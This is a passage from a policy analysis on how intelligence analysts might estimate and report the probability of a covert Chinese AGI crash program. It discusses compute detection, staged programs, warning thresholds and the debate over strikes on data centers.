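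| Inspections of buildings and files | No | Well |
| Reviews of code and monitoring of chip use | No | Poorly, since both would be training large models |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. They are also the best ways to tell a crash program apart from commercial competition, because they can reveal orders and payments. A photograph of a data center can't show whether its owner gave up profitable customers on government orders.

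*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over hunting for secret data centers, partly because very few companies can make the chips. This works less well for China, since a growing share of its chips comes from its own factories, where foreigners can't count them. Even so, evidence of a few large deliveries to a buyer with no customers would be more informative than another estimate of national capacity.

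The check on missing researchers may become less useful. Scher points out that AI research currently requires both experts and compute, but will require only compute once AI systems can do the research themselves. AI systems already do a growing share of the work at leading companies. A future crash program might therefore need only a few people from the list of 200. The analyst would then have to lower the 50 percent figure and put more effort into tracing chips.

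### Hiding a program and staging one

A state that hides a crash program has to give up some speed. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a very large training run (10²⁷ calculations) lasting two years would need about 20,000 H100 chips and 32 megawatts. Only about 50 American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough electricity to disguise that load. A developer could instead split the run among hundreds of small sites, but even 16 chips and their cooling use as much electricity as 20 homes and, unlike most businesses, run day and night.

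Power companies have found hidden loads of this size. Parshall estimates that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites. Theft fell by more than 80 percent after the utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded. The method would work much less well against a government, which could tell its own power companies to alter their records. A foreign analyst would need a source inside one of those companies.

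*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible underwater, but that hands-on maintenance would be extremely difficult. Slow repairs would make such a site much less useful to a government in a hurry. The best time to detect one would be during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

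A state might also stage a program that doesn't exist, to frighten a rival or make it waste money. The signs would be things that are easy to produce without a real program, such as speeches, impressive buildings and leaked documents. For example, we might expect a leaked document describing a secret Chinese AGI program 20 percent of the time if the program is real (hypothesis A), 30 percent of the time if it is staged (F), and 1 percent of the time under each of the other four hypotheses. With the starting probabilities used for China, the leak raises A from 3 percent to about 20 percent and F from 5 percent to about 50 percent, which makes a staged program the most likely explanation.

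The analyst should then look for something a staged program would avoid paying for. If the government really has taken chips from paying customers for the project, the probability of A rises to about 82 percent and the probability of F falls to about 8 percent.

AI makes leaks less trustworthy. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise, which will make human sources more important. If easily made forgeries raised the chance of a leak under the other four hypotheses from 1 percent to 5 percent, the same document would raise the probability of hypothesis A to only 9 percent.

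But human sources can deceive too. Scher suggests financial rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families, which would encourage people to invent secrets as well as reveal real ones. Curveball, the engineer who made up Iraq's mobile weapons facilities, was seeking asylum in Germany when he told his story. A source's account should therefore lead to something the analyst can check, such as a site, a delivery or a colleague's name.

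### Reporting the result

Analysts should state the probability of a crash program separately from their confidence in the evidence. Two analysts can both say 5 percent when one has searched for years with good sources and the other has hardly looked. The first analyst's figure will probably change little with next month's news, while one good report could raise the second's to 30 percent. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets American analytic standards, forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

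A report on China might read:

> China almost certainly has no crash AGI program. The probability that it has one is between 0.6 and 4 percent. Confidence in this judgment is moderate. Several kinds of evidence agree, but all of it is public, one person made the estimates, and a separate hidden project would leave few traces.

Phrases like "almost certainly" need numbers beside them. The directive uses that phrase for probabilities from 95 to 99 percent, but some readers will take it to mean the question is settled.

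The report should also record the reason for each dissent and its effect on the estimate, for example, "One agency believes that a secret project would not need the leading companies' chips, which raises the probability from 0.6 to 4 percent." Readers can then see what the disagreement is about and what evidence would settle it. Junior analysts may not want to contradict their superiors in writing. For safety disputes inside a government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving each dissenter a representative who argues the case without revealing the dissenter's name. An intelligence agency could do the same for its analysts.

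Finally, the report should name dated observations that would change the judgment. The table lists some for a starting probability of 2 percent, and the last one would lower that probability.

| Observation | Deadline | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources show that the state has moved chips from paying customers to one AGI project | June 30, 2027 | About 34% |
| A whole team from the list of 200 researchers has been out of sight for six months, and nobody can name its employer | June 30, 2027 | About 17% |
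| A new kind of search, with a 60 percent chance of success, traces payments for chips and finds nothing suspicious | December 31, 2027 | About 0.9% |

With these figures on record, analysts who doubted the program can't decide after a team disappears that disappearances never mattered.

### What officials might do with the judgment

RAND has tested how people might respond to a report of a Chinese crash program. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first received an American intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. That is about 1.1 percent of China's GDP, almost three times the share of American GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a performance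 threshold that represented AGI and asked for government support.

The participants asked whether the technical claims, including the 12-month timetable, were believable. They also asked what was holding American companies back, how exactly the United States would be worse off if China got AGI first, and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

Participants often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to better understand frontier AI at home and abroad. Those who worried most about falling behind China favored speeding up American work or slowing down China's, while those who worried most about AI's dangers were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country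 to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

The exercise told participants that a decision had been reported, rather than giving them a 4 percent or 40 percent chance that it had been made, so it can't show how officials would handle uncertainty about whether the program exists. In Rich Girven's shorter account of the exercise, China announces the program instead. An analyst would treat those two openings differently, because an announcement is more consistent with open mobilization or a program for show than with a secret program. Either way, a program that large with a deadline that short would have to start taking chips and power almost immediately, so a real government could test the report within weeks.

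Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security official, has proposed preparing for much more drastic responses. His *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI, holding an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China, and preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) highlighted the most extreme option. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

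It makes sense to work that out before a crisis, whatever one thinks of the strikes, because a government that hasn't set a standard in advance may accept whatever evidence it has when it is frightened. But the standard would have to cover more than the existence of a program. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a program exists, a 50 percent chance that an existing program is close to success, and a 50 percent chance that bombing would stop a program that close. The chance that an attack would prevent an imminent Chinese AGI is then only 20 percent. Stokes himself concluded that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, at least not yet.

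The arms analyst William Hartung called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers over how China might later use them. Stokes thought sabotage by cyberattack might be less dangerous. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the CNAS report's statement that such attacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Officials who believe that may order such an attack on weaker evidence.

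Some strategists want the threat of sabotage to deter every country from racing to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that this theory depends on states detecting their rivals' progress. If they can't tell a crash program from a busy cloud company, they may attack a company by mistake or leave a crash program alone because it looks like ordinary business.

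### The probability at which to warn

The right time to warn depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If analysts stay silent, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If they warn, it is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Warning is better when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, analysts should warn when they think a crash program is more than 50 percent likely. If a miss is nine times as harmful, they should warn above 10 percent. *M*, the harm from a miss, should include only harm that a warning could prevent, since a warning that nobody can act on has no benefit.

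Each response has its own threshold, because some are much more harmful than others if there is no program. The harm values in this table are illustrative.

| Response | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with failing to act | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Assign more people to look | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Warn leaders privately | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Start a rival crash program | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Bomb data centers | 19 to 1 | 95% |

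With these figures, a 4 percent chance of a Chinese crash program would justify a better search but nothing else in the table. A 0.6 percent chance would not justify even a better search, except to someone who thinks missing a program would be several hundred times as bad as a wasted search.

How likely a crash program must be to justify a response depends on the ratio between the harm of acting on a false alarm and the harm of missing a real program. That threshold doesn't fall just because both harms are enormous. People who favor a strong response often argue that a miss would be so catastrophic that even a tiny probability is enough. This is a good argument for precautions that would do little harm if the alarm were false. But launching a rival crash program or a military strike over a false alarm could also be catastrophic, because it could start a reckless race or a war between nuclear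 powers.

The same costs can be used to value the checks described at the start of the section. If the probability of a crash program is 5 percent, an official with a 10 percent threshold raises no alarm, and the expected loss is 0.45 times the cost of a false alarm. The check on researchers would cut this to about 0.27, because it would catch half of the real programs while causing only a few false alarms. More budget data would leave the expected loss at 0.45.

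### Who gains from each error

Many people benefit if Washington believes that China is racing. American AI companies can ask for public money, looser energy rules and government data, much as the participants in RAND's exercise recommended. Intelligence agencies and think tanks get attention and funding. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas made a Chinese program seem likely and terrifying. In China, laboratories and provincial officials who want money from Beijing have similar reasons to exaggerate.

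Others would benefit if a real crash program went undetected, and a Chinese government running one in secret would benefit most. Companies that sell chips to China want Washington to relax, and diplomats may not want an accusation to ruin their talks. People who hope for an agreement to slow AI down have a motive to believe that China isn't racing, because that makes an agreement look more achievable.

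Analysts' own interests can also affect when they warn. If they expect a public inquiry after missing a threat but only mild embarrassment after a false alarm, they will warn on weaker evidence than is best for the country. After a scandal over a false alarm, such as the one over Iraq's weapons, they can feel pressure to wait for stronger evidence than is best.

A person with a stake in the answer may still be right, but they would probably say the same thing whether or not it was true, so their statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves much more weight. An analyst should pay attention if an American laboratory asking for subsidies says that China has no crash program, or if a company that sells chips to China warns that it has found one.
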